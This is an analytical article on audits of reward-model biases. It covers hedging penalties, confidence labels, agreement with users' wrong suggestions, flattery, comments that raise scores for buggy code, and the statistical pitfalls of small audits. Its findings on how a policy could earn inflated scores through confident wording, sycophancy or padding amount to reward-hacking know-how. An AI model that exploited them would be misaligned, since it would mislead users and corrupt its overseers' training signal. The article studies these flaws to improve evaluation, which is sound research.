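Suppose a response is 1,000 bytes long and has a log probability of −300 under Llama 3.1 8B, while the median for the other models is −350. Then s_m is −0.30, the panel's value is −0.35 and Δs_m is +0.05, so the response is more typical of Llama 3.1 8B than of the panel.

The panel had ten chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The responses came from a public dataset of prompts from real users and answers from 24 language models. Fein and colleagues used 2,400 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. For each reward model and each panel model, they calculated the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward over all 4,800 responses. The table shows the results for six of the panel models and the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the study.

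| Panel model | V2, Llama-3.1-8B | V2, Qwen3-8B | V2, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Average size over all ten, ignoring sign | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

These correlations are weak. Squaring a rank correlation gives roughly the share of the variation in reward ranks associated with the feature. An average correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1 per cent, 0.25 to about 6 per cent, and 0.37, the largest value in the table, to about 14 per cent. The other two reward models had similar averages, 0.08 for the Allen Institute's and 0.10 for DeBERTa.

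Fein and colleagues warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if the reward model favours the style of the policy's own base model. They cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank responses from their own base family slightly higher. However, the correlations Fein and colleagues report give little support to the idea that reward models favour their own base. The V2 model based on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with its own base and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the Qwen3-0.6B version had a slightly negative correlation with its base. The Llama-based V2 model favoured text typical of Llama 3.1 8B, but by barely more than the Qwen3-8B version did, and its correlation with Qwen2.5-7B was higher than with Llama 3.1 8B.

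All five reward models correlated positively with Qwen2.5-7B, between 0.18 and 0.37. One of them, DeBERTa, is older than Qwen2.5-7B and can't have learned its style from training data, so something other than familiarity must explain at least part of the pattern.

The V2 models gave lower scores to text typical of the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, and higher scores to text typical of some newer models. Differences in answer quality are one possible explanation, since a good reward model should produce this pattern if newer models write better answers. The dataset includes responses from many models of different strength, and the test doesn't hold their quality constant.

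Differences between prompts could also produce the correlation. It pools responses to 2,400 prompts, and rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale, as the pooled correlations between length and score showed. Suppose code is more predictable to Qwen2.5-7B than to the other panel models, and a reward model gives higher scores on coding prompts. The correlation would then be positive even if style had no effect on which response to a given prompt scored higher.

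Fein and colleagues repeated the analysis with another type of correlation, other length adjustments and different panels, and the correlations remained significant. None of these checks compares responses to the same prompt. The dataset has two responses per prompt, so a better test would check whether the one with the higher Δs_m tends to get the higher reward, preferably among pairs of equal quality.

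The method also needs a language model's token probabilities, so it can't be used to test for the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models are sensitive to those styles too. Skywork trained its 2024 reward models on OffsetBias, whose responses were written by models from both companies.

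## Confident wording, hedging and agreement with the user

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" affects how much a reader trusts an answer, and users may not check an answer that repeats what they already believe. *One Bias After Another* tests the five reward models from its length audit on both hedging and agreement with the user.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein and colleagues wrote each candidate answer to a question in two ways. The direct version begins "The answer is", and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Nothing else differs. They used four sets of questions with known answers:

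- GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics problems (7,468 questions)
- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (13,542)
- BigBench, a mix of 18 multiple-choice tasks (5,567)
- PlausibleQA, factual questions with the three most plausible wrong answers (738)

A right and a wrong answer, each direct or hedged, make four texts. The paper holds that a reward model capable of the task should score them in this order:

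r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

The middle step is safe because both answers have the same wording and only one is right. The first step is reasonable for these questions, which have settled answers, because hedging a right answer makes the reader check it needlessly. The first step would be a poor rule for questions that experts dispute.

The last step is the most open to dispute, because a hedged wrong answer is still wrong. The case for the hedge depends on how readers respond to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time after a strongly confident opening or a plain one such as "The answer is", and looked it up about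 90 per cent of the time after a hedge. So a wrong answer is likely to mislead readers unless it is hedged, which usually prompts them to check.

There is also an argument from incentives. Let g be the score gained by hedging a wrong answer and l the score lost by hedging a right one:

g = r(wrong, hedged) − r(wrong, direct)

l = r(right, direct) − r(right, hedged)

A policy that is right with probability p gains on average from hedging when (1 − p)·g > p·l. If g and l are both positive, that means

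p < g / (g + l)

Suppose hedging raises the reward for a wrong answer by g and lowers the reward for a right answer by l. If g equals l, hedging increases the expected reward whenever the policy is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. If l is three times g, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If l is positive but g is negative, meaning the reward model scores hedged wrong answers below direct ones, the policy has no incentive to express doubt, however unsure it is. This is a better reason to score hedged wrong answers above direct ones than any claim that a hedged mistake is a good answer.

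The condition that the reward model be capable of the task also matters. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a question, the first and last terms of the ranking are equal, so all the terms between them must be equal too, and hedging should make no difference to the score.

The table shows how often the hedged wrong answer scored higher than the direct wrong answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
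|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |

On school mathematics, the Llama-based V2 model scored 0.7 per cent, giving the direct wrong answer the higher score in more than 99 cases out of 100. A reward model that ignored the hedge would score about 50 per cent, so this result is striking even if one rejects the last step of the ranking.

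The Allen Institute's model did the opposite on PlausibleQA, and a second measurement suggests why. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the direct answers correctly, then measured how often it favoured the direct version of the right answer over the hedged one. On PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute's model favoured the direct version 84.6 per cent of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 23.5 per cent of the time on questions it got wrong. Its preference for directness therefore depended on whether it could identify the right answer, as it should. On MMLU, the Llama-based V2 model favoured the direct version 99.7 per cent of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6 per cent when it did not, so its preference hardly depended on the question.

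All of these figures are based on a single phrase, "I'm not entirely sure". Few people would begin an answer to an arithmetic problem that way, and the phrase doesn't identify what is uncertain. Reward models might give higher scores to answers that use "probably" or explain which step is uncertain.

### Accuracy when the right answer is hedged

The last step is debatable, but a hedged right answer should score higher than a direct wrong one. The next table gives averages over the four question sets. The middle column averages the published rates, and the first column adds back the drop that Fein and colleagues report.

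| Reward model | Direct right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |

Adding seven words of doubt to correct answers was enough to make the Llama-based V2 model score wrong answers higher more than half the time. On GSM8K-MC alone, it scored the hedged correct answers higher only 26.5 per cent of the time.

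The four newer models lose two to three times as many points for hedging as DeBERTa does. Among the newer models, though, the drop doesn't grow with accuracy. The weakest, with 0.6 billion parameters, has the largest drop, and the two most accurate have the smallest.

DeBERTa's low accuracy doesn't explain its small drop. A shift of a given size changes the win rate most when a model starts near 50 per cent, as DeBERTa does. On the bell-curve scale used earlier for RM-Bench, the hedge moves the newer models by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations and DeBERTa by only about 0.24. Part of the reason may be that DeBERTa tends to score longer answers higher. The hedge more than doubles the length of a short sentence, so the extra words could offset part of the penalty for the doubt.

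The ranking also favours models that penalise hedging to some extent. A model that recognises a right answer should prefer it stated plainly, so a model that recognises more right answers will mark down hedges more often. But the newer models penalise hedging too heavily, by about as much as the difference between their scores for a right answer and a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested the same DeBERTa model with questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strongly confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Each response was only an opening phrase with no answer after it, so the scores are hard to compare with those of whole sentences. They do show that DeBERTa favored plain statements over emphatic ones.

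The labels used to train DeBERTa have a slight bias in the same direction. In its four training datasets, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Strongly confident wording was also a little more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72, so annotators did not favour it.

No comparable count exists for the V2 training data. Most of the human-checked V2 pairs have an objective answer, and in such pairs a response that begins with doubt may well be wrong more often. That would teach a reward model to associate hedging with mistakes, which holds on average but misleads the model when the hedged answer is correct.

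### Confidence scores attached to an answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had already found a preference for confidence in reward models, using a more explicit signal. They had observed that chat models report higher confidence in their answers after RLHF than before it, and suspected that the reward models were the cause.

They took RewardBench's pairs and added a system prompt that asks for a response followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then attached a random rating to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared four conditions:

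1. The original pairs, with no ratings.
2. The chosen response with a low rating against the rejected response with a high one.
3. The chosen response with a high rating against the same response with a low one.
4. The rejected response with a high rating against the same response with a low one.

The main test covered ArmoRM and a Tulu chat model trained with DPO. Both usually ranked the original pairs correctly. In the second condition, which reversed the ratings, they picked the rejected response much more often. In the third and fourth conditions, they consistently favoured the high rating, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one.

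Only the fourth condition clearly tests overconfidence. Favouring a high confidence rating on a good answer is sensible, and a reader has a fair reason to look for another answer when one rates its own confidence 2 out of 10. Even in the fourth condition, a "rejected" response isn't always wrong. One rejected response in the paper, on how to detail a car, describes washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming and contains no obvious error. A reward model would be right to prefer a confidence rating of 9 over 2 for that response.

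The other reward models tested all favoured high ratings to some degree. This preference was weaker when Leng and colleagues removed the system prompt and left only the ratings, so it depends partly on the prompt telling the reward model to expect a rating.

ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's 2024 collection, so a preference for confident prose could have passed into those labels. But the responses it labelled rarely if ever ended in a numerical rating, so the test doesn't show how much of the preference was passed on.

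### Low, medium and high confidence

Fein and colleagues adapted this test to questions with checkable answers, which avoids the problem of the car-cleaning example. They replaced the numbers with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favour particular numbers on a scale regardless of their meaning. For each question they recorded two things:

1. Whether the reward model gave the right answer the highest score among the options.
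2. Which of the three confidence labels, added to the end of the right answer, gave it the highest score.

They calculated the rank correlation between the two. A positive correlation means a reward model tends to favour "high" on questions where it can pick out the right answer and lower labels where it can't.

| Reward model | Correlation between label and correctness |
|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 |
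| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.182 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.001 |

To illustrate these correlations, suppose there are only two labels and a reward model ranks 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it favours "high" on 50 of those 70 and on 10 of the other 30, the correlation is 0.36, close to the result for the Llama-based V2 model. If it favours "high" on 42 of the 70 and 16 of the 30, the correlation is 0.06, about the level of the smallest V2 model, and the label is almost no help in predicting whether the ranking is correct.

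As the paper describes it, the procedure attaches the confidence labels to the correct answer, so "high" is always the right label. A reward model that always chose "high" would never be wrong, but its choices would not vary and so could not correlate with anything. The test measures whether a model's preference for confidence tracks its ability to recognise the correct answer. It can't show whether the model would wrongly favour "high" on a false answer.

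The Llama-based V2 model does best here, although it was among the models that penalized hedged answers most. These results are compatible because its preference for "The answer is" over the hedged sentence was nearly total on most question sets, which left no room for variation between questions. A labelled rating, in a prompt that asks for one, may affect the score less, so differences between questions can still show. A developer who wants a policy to express doubt would learn little from this model's score for a hedge in ordinary prose, and somewhat more from its score for a label.

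### Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion

Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, covers several behaviours. The simplest is agreeing with a user's factual claim. To test for this, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options, to the user's question. They then checked whether the reward model gave that option the highest score.

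The test includes only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first when the user made no suggestion. A reward model that can't identify the answer might reasonably use the user's belief as a clue, but on these questions, a model that follows a wrong suggestion is ranking it above an answer it had previously ranked first.

| Reward model | Scores the user's wrong suggestion highest | Scores the user's right suggestion highest |
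|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. Even the best model followed the user's wrong suggestion on almost a quarter of questions, and the Allen Institute's model did so on more than half. DeBERTa followed suggestions equally often whether they were right or wrong.

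In the second column, the user suggests the right answer, which each model had already ranked first without the suggestion. The Llama-based V2 model still scored another answer higher on 10.7 per cent of questions. A bias toward agreeing with the user can't explain this, so the added sentence must affect the scores in other ways, perhaps on questions where the top two answers had nearly equal scores. Some of the changes in the first column may have the same cause. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence of similar length would show how many.

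Lucky guesses also get through the filter. Suppose a reward model recognises the right answer on 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 15 of those right by chance, so 15 of the 55 questions that pass the filter are guesses. If it followed the user on only those 15, its agreement rate would be 27 per cent, even though it never gave up an answer it could recognise. This could account for a good part of the V2 models' rates, but the Allen Institute's model would have to be guessing on most questions to reach 58 per cent this way.

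The results by question set fit this explanation. The Llama-based V2 model followed wrong suggestions on 51.0 per cent of the school mathematics questions but only 11.7 per cent of PlausibleQA's. The mathematics answers are numbers without working, so a reward model has to solve each problem itself to judge them. A wrong suggestion can easily reverse a narrow lead for the right number.

A correct suggestion from the user can help a reward model on questions it had got wrong. The Allen Institute's model moved to the right answer on 96.3 per cent of such mathematics questions, compared with 50.2 per cent for the Llama-based V2 model. The Allen Institute's model also has a high rate of agreement with wrong suggestions, since it gives the user's opinion a lot of weight in both cases.

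Older preference data may have taught reward models to favour agreement with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that a match with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. DeBERTa was trained partly on those dialogues and has the highest rate of agreement with wrong suggestions in the table, but its weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would explain that rate equally well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that training on preferences can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

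### Agreeing and flattering

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested sycophancy, and the result looks much more reassuring. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and used the double rewriting described earlier to write a more and a less sycophantic reply to each. Their four reward models chose the more sycophantic reply about as often as people did, or slightly less.

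The two studies measure different things. Agreeing means accepting what the user claims, while flattering means praising or pleasing the user. "Great question, you've clearly thought about this, but the answer is 12" flatters without agreeing. "The answer is 14", said to a user who wrongly suggested 14, agrees without flattering. The replies that Fein and colleagues scored contain no praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues define their feature as excessive agreement with the user, but their example reply to a question about exercise says the user is "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful. That is mostly flattery, since the user had made no claim to agree with.

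Opinion questions also have no answer key, so this test compares the reward models' choices with people's. People chose the sycophantic reply about half the time, but a model can match that rate while choosing it on different pairs. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Because people were split about evenly, choices unrelated to theirs would differ on about 50 per cent, however often the model chose the sycophantic reply. The models were therefore only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the sycophantic reply.

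Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial chat models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as judges. These models favoured the sycophantic reply roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. In this test, they were much more susceptible to flattery than Skywork-style reward models.

The human standard also has a weakness, because participants were reading replies to other people's questions, and praise for a stranger is easier to dismiss than praise for oneself. Users who had written the questions might have chosen the flattering reply more often.

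*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately measures giving up a correct answer under pressure, repeating a user's subjective opinion, and social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image. The measure of social sycophancy comes from the ELEPHANT benchmark, which scores advice on whether it offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the chat models tested on ELEPHANT sided with whichever party to a moral conflict the user spoke for in 48 per cent of cases, and preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy. Neither of the reward-model audits covers social sycophancy, so a reward model could pass both and still give a higher score to advice that spares the user's feelings at the expense of the truth.

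## Why audits of the same models disagree

A result from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), an open-source toolkit for examining reward models, seems to contradict other audits of confident wording. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the updated version of Skywork's smaller 2024 model, appeared to penalise confident wording (effect size −2.08), while ArmoRM, which labelled most of that model's training data, appeared to reward it (+2.40). In *One Bias After Another*, however, Skywork's V2 models usually scored a plainly stated answer above the same answer with a hedge, on thousands of questions.

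The two studies tested different Skywork models with different training data, so both could be right. But Nadaf's figure comes from only two pairs of responses, too few to establish even the direction of a bias.

### What two pairs can show

Each pair in Nadaf's test has the same content written once with hedges and once in an authoritative tone. Let δ be the score of the authoritative version minus the score of the hedged one. The effect size, known as Cohen's d, is the average of δ divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much δ varies between pairs:

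d = mean(δ) / sd(δ)

Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large, but the −2.08 comes from only two pairs and doesn't show that the drop in score was large. If the authoritative version scored 1 point lower in one pair and 2 points lower in the other, the mean difference would be −1.5, the standard deviation 0.71, and d −2.12. Drops of 0.01 and 0.02 would give the same d. With two pairs, a d of about −2 shows only that the authoritative version scored lower in both and that one drop was about twice the other. Nadaf's figure for sycophancy, −5.82, also comes from two pairs, and shows only that the two drops were closer in size. The repetition test has a single pair, which has no spread, so d came out as infinite.

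With two pairs, a sign test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5, because both pairs would go the same way half the time by chance if the Skywork model had no preference. Even if every pair went the same way, it would take six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. A t-test, which also uses the size of the differences, gives a p-value of about 0.21. Its 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from about 11 standard deviations below zero to 7 above.

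Nadaf calls the effect sizes only directional and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature. But the paper's summary of findings includes the penalty for confidence without giving the number of pairs.

A second measurement in the same paper gives the opposite sign. Nadaf compared the Skywork model's internal activations on contrasting texts to find a direction for each of six concepts, then added each direction to the activations and measured the change in score. The confidence direction raised the score (slope +0.766), and the hedging direction raised it almost as much (+0.711). The other four directions also raised it. Confidence and hedging should have opposite effects, so their directions probably share something else, such as a general sign of quality. I wouldn't use either measurement to decide whether this model rewards confident wording.

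### How precise 100 pairs are

Several audits use 100 or 200 pairs per feature. If a reward model picks the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent. This is consistent with both a model that has almost no length preference and one that picks the longer version more than twice as often as the shorter one. Narrowing the interval to ±3 percentage points takes about 1,000 pairs.

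The length test by Bharadwaj and colleagues is close to this example. Their four reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time on 100 questions. Averaging over four models adds less precision than using four times as many questions, because the models judged the same pairs and learned from the same data. The finding that the models favour longer answers more than people do still holds, because people chose the longer version only 33.7 per cent of the time, with an interval of about 24 to 43. But chance alone could explain a smaller gap, such as one audit of 100 pairs finding a skew of 45 per cent and another finding 58.

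*One Bias After Another* tested a single hedge on thousands of questions, but adding questions doesn't show how a reward model scores other wordings.

### Comments and docstrings in code

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, September 2026) showed how much the exact wording can matter. Weon and Kang audited two sizes of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, so their figures don't carry over to Skywork's or InternLM's models. But their design avoids a weakness of most other audits, because a computer can check whether an edit has changed a program's correctness.

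They took 353 short Python problems from a public set called MBPP and made four versions of each solution:

1. The reference solution, which passes the problem's unit tests.
2. A buggy copy with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, which fails them.
3. The correct solution with added comments and a docstring, the description that programmers put at the start of a function.
4. The buggy copy with the same kind of additions.

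They then ran the tests again on the commented versions. One problem asks for the cubes of a list of numbers. The short correct solution scored −0.984, and the short buggy one, which calculates fourth powers, scored −1.131. Adding comments raised the buggy solution's score to −0.955, higher than the short correct solution's.

Adding comments raised the smaller model's score by an average of 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. A short correct solution scored 0.158 higher than a short buggy one, so adding comments to the buggy code could almost close the gap. The model chose the short correct solution over the commented buggy one 50.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

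Adding a single comment line with no docstring lowered the score by 0.227 on correct code and 0.199 on buggy code, although an auditor might conclude that the model rewards longer code. Weon and Kang describe the model as penalizing a bare comment and rewarding a docstring of the same size, but the bare comment was a much smaller edit. Their other templates give a fairer comparison.

| Addition to correct code | Change in score |
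|---|---|
| One bare comment line | −0.227 |
| Template A: docstring, comments inside the code and a closing comment | +0.083 |
| Template B: opening comment, docstring listing inputs and outputs, and a comment before the result | −0.159 |
| Template C: a comment at the end of each statement, no docstring | −1.150 |
| Template D: docstring at the top of the file and blank lines, no comments | −0.340 |

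Code with template A averages 466 characters and code with template B averages 474, with the same average number of lines, yet one template raised the score and the other lowered it. Any adjustment based on length alone would shift both effects by nearly the same amount. Since the effects are 0.242 apart, at least one would still be about 0.12 or more from zero.

Weon and Kang also tried a length adjustment, using a method called residualisation. It predicts the score from surface features φ by regression, using other problems, and subtracts the prediction:

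adjusted score = score − predicted score(φ)

Adjusting for length alone worsened template A's effect from 0.083 to 0.620. This could happen only if the regression slope was negative, meaning that longer code scored lower. Within a problem, though, the longest version scored higher, so the negative slope must come mostly from differences between problems, and the adjustment wrongly raised the scores of longer versions.

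Correcting for nine formatting features instead, including comment count and whether there was a docstring, brought the effects of the bare comment and template A to within 0.04 of zero. It also changed template B's effect from −0.159 to +0.195 and doubled template D's penalty to −0.695.

The sign of the effect also depended on the size of the reward model. The larger DeBERTa lowered its score by 0.335 when correct code had the same additions that the smaller one rewarded. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the smaller model preferred the buggy solution with comments to the short correct one 98.6 per cent of the time. Two careful audits of how DeBERTa responds to comments could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with a narrow interval.

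The study also shows why comparing published intervals by eye can be misleading. Template A's effect on correct code was 0.083 (interval 0.011 to 0.157) before the nine-feature adjustment and −0.041 (−0.110 to 0.031) afterwards. The intervals overlap, but both estimates use the same problems, and the average change within a problem was −0.124 (−0.142 to −0.104). *One Bias After Another* uses overlapping intervals to conclude that a correction left the V2 models' length correlations unchanged. For the Llama-based model, it also prints a corrected value of 0.305, which lies outside the reported interval of 0.256 to 0.298. This is probably a copying error, because the Qwen3-8B model has the same corrected value.

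### Reward Auditor

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used response pairs from RM-Bench to test how sensitive 26 reward models, including nine from Skywork and InternLM, were to ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt: quotation marks around it, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, added length, markdown, translation, and translation combined with added detail and markdown.

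Most audits count how often the response a reward model prefers changes. Zang and colleagues instead measure the model's confidence in each preference, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. If that confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still picks the right response and its accuracy stays the same, but their measure drops by 0.40.

For each reward model and each kind of change, the procedure has four steps:

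1. Calculate the confidence for every pair before and after the change, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard deviation. This gives an effect size, and a positive value means lost confidence.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random many times, to see how often chance produces a test statistic as large as the real one. With 999 rounds and no match, the p-value is 1/1,000.
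4. Correct for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time even if nothing were wrong.

The correction is a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. With ten tests, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest, 0.010 for the next, and so on. Zang and colleagues loosen the limits for groups of tests in which real effects seem more common.

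The table shows effect sizes for RM-Bench's chat pairs.

| Reward model | Typing errors | Added length | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.174 | 0.190 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.255 | 0.435 | 0.436 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.050 | −0.197 | −0.107 | 0.347 | 0.435 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 | −0.382 | −0.489 | 0.449 | 0.549 |
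| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.387 | −0.062 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.465 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 0.260 | −0.062 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.515 |

The confidence of InternLM's 20B model fell little or not at all when the responses became longer or gained markdown, but it fell somewhat when the prompt contained noise. This also happened in maths, where adding a random link after the question lowered its confidence by 0.212 but did not lower that of Skywork's 8B v0.2 model. A reward model can look stable in one audit and fragile in another simply because one audit changes the responses and the other changes the prompt.

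The test looks only for losses, so a gain never counts as significant. The Llama-based V2 model's −0.489 for markdown is treated as no risk, although it is one of the largest shifts in its row. The significance marks are also hard to reproduce from the effect sizes. In the chat results, a shift of 0.109 is marked significant for one model, but a shift of 0.192 for Skywork's 27B v0.2 is not, although both models judged the same pairs. The correction may explain some of this, but the effect sizes are safer to compare than the marks.

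Effect sizes don't measure practical harm either. On helpfulness pairs from RewardBench, Nadaf found an average score difference between the two responses of 6.4 for Skywork's 8B v0.2 model and 0.08 for ArmoRM. A difference of 6.4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.998, and half that difference still gives 0.96. A difference of 0.08 corresponds to 0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both models on one scale but hides that ArmoRM's confidence was already barely above chance.

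### When a rewrite changes the answer

Two examples in *Reward Auditor* show how rewriting a response can spoil a test by changing whether the answer is correct. One question asks for the weekday of the 23rd of a month that begins on a Monday. The original response correctly gives Tuesday, but the longer version, which should differ only in length, contains a counting error and gives Wednesday. In the other example, the original response calls the Danish dish flæskesteg roast beef, and the version with synonyms correctly calls it roasted pork belly.

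The roast beef looks like one of the errors that RM-Bench inserts in its rejected responses. If the rewriting removed it, both responses would be correct, and a good reward model should be less confident in its preference. This may partly explain why synonyms hurt so many models in chat, where changing one word can remove the error, but had little effect on most of them in maths and code. The Llama-based V2 model is an exception, with an effect of 0.228 in maths.

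The program Weon and Kang used to create bugs also reformatted the code, while the correct solutions kept their original layout, so formatting alone could help identify the buggy versions. They fixed this by applying the same reformatting to every solution. Rewriting both versions of a response with one language model follows the same reasoning.

Some side effects are harder to remove. In a separate test of a model that ranks answers to questions, Weon and Kang substituted synonyms for the words an answer shared with its question. A language model judged that 93 per cent of the edits had not changed whether the text contained the answer, but it rated fluency at 2.7 out of 5 after the edits, down from 4.8. A drop in the ranking model's score could therefore reflect clumsy prose as well as the loss of shared words.

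Natural pairs, such as two drafts from the same chat model, avoid these problems and better show how a reward model behaves on ordinary responses. But length, formatting and quality often change together in natural pairs, so rewritten pairs are better for finding which feature caused the behavior, provided that someone checks the rewrites.

### One model and several answers about length

Even accurate measurements can seem to conflict when they compare different things. The Llama-based V2 model has at least five published results on length.

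| Comparison | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct maths solution gets longer (*One Bias After Another*) | Accuracy falls 7.5 points | Penalises length |
| Responses to all RewardBench 2 prompts together (*One Bias After Another*) | Correlation +0.267 | Favours length |
| Responses to the same open-ended question (*One Bias After Another*) | Correlation +0.134 | Slightly favours length |
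| Responses to the same maths problem (*One Bias After Another*) | Correlation +0.022 | Neutral |
| Both chat responses get longer (*Reward Auditor*) | Confidence rises, effect size −0.382 | No risk |

The pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, and lengthening only the correct maths solution tests the model at a length few ordinary responses reach. *Reward Auditor* appears from its notation to lengthen both responses, which mostly cancels any bonus or penalty for length, so it tests whether the model can still tell the responses apart. The five results are therefore compatible.

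Lamparth and colleagues list *One Bias After Another* among studies showing that reward models track length independently of content quality. That summary is fair, but it covers both penalties and preferences for length, so a reader can't tell from it whether a given model favors longer or shorter responses.

The measured bias also depends on the standard for a correct choice. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues audited chose lists about as often as people did, so they had little or no bias by the human standard. Putting an answer in a list doesn't change whether it is correct, so if correctness were the standard, the neutral rate would be 50 per cent and the bias would be nearly 40 percentage points. For length, the same models chose the longer version at a rate 10 points above an even split but 26 points above the human rate. Correctness is the better standard for a maths solution,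 but it can't show whether a reader would want a list.

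## What happens when the scores select or train a model

In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy, which then writes new responses to be scored. Both methods optimize for high scores, so a bias too weak to matter in most single comparisons can still shape the result. For example, the top few of 64 responses are often close in quality, so a small bonus for style can decide which one is kept.

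### The style of the best of N drafts

A simple model shows how large the effect of best-of-N should be. Let R be a draft's score and S a style feature such as length, both measured in standard deviations from their averages over the drafts for one prompt. If R and S are jointly normal with correlation r, then

S = r·R + √(1 − r²)·Z

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of R. Choosing the draft with the highest R reveals nothing about Z, which still averages zero. The expected style of the chosen draft is therefore

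E[S] = r · e_N

where e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

| Drafts, N | e_N | Style shift if r = 0.10 | Style shift if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

As an illustration, if length and score had a correlation of 0.10 within a prompt, and the drafts varied in length with a standard deviation of 60 words, the highest-scoring of 64 drafts would be about 14 words longer than average, or 14 words shorter if the correlation were negative. Fein and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of this size, on average, for their five reward models.

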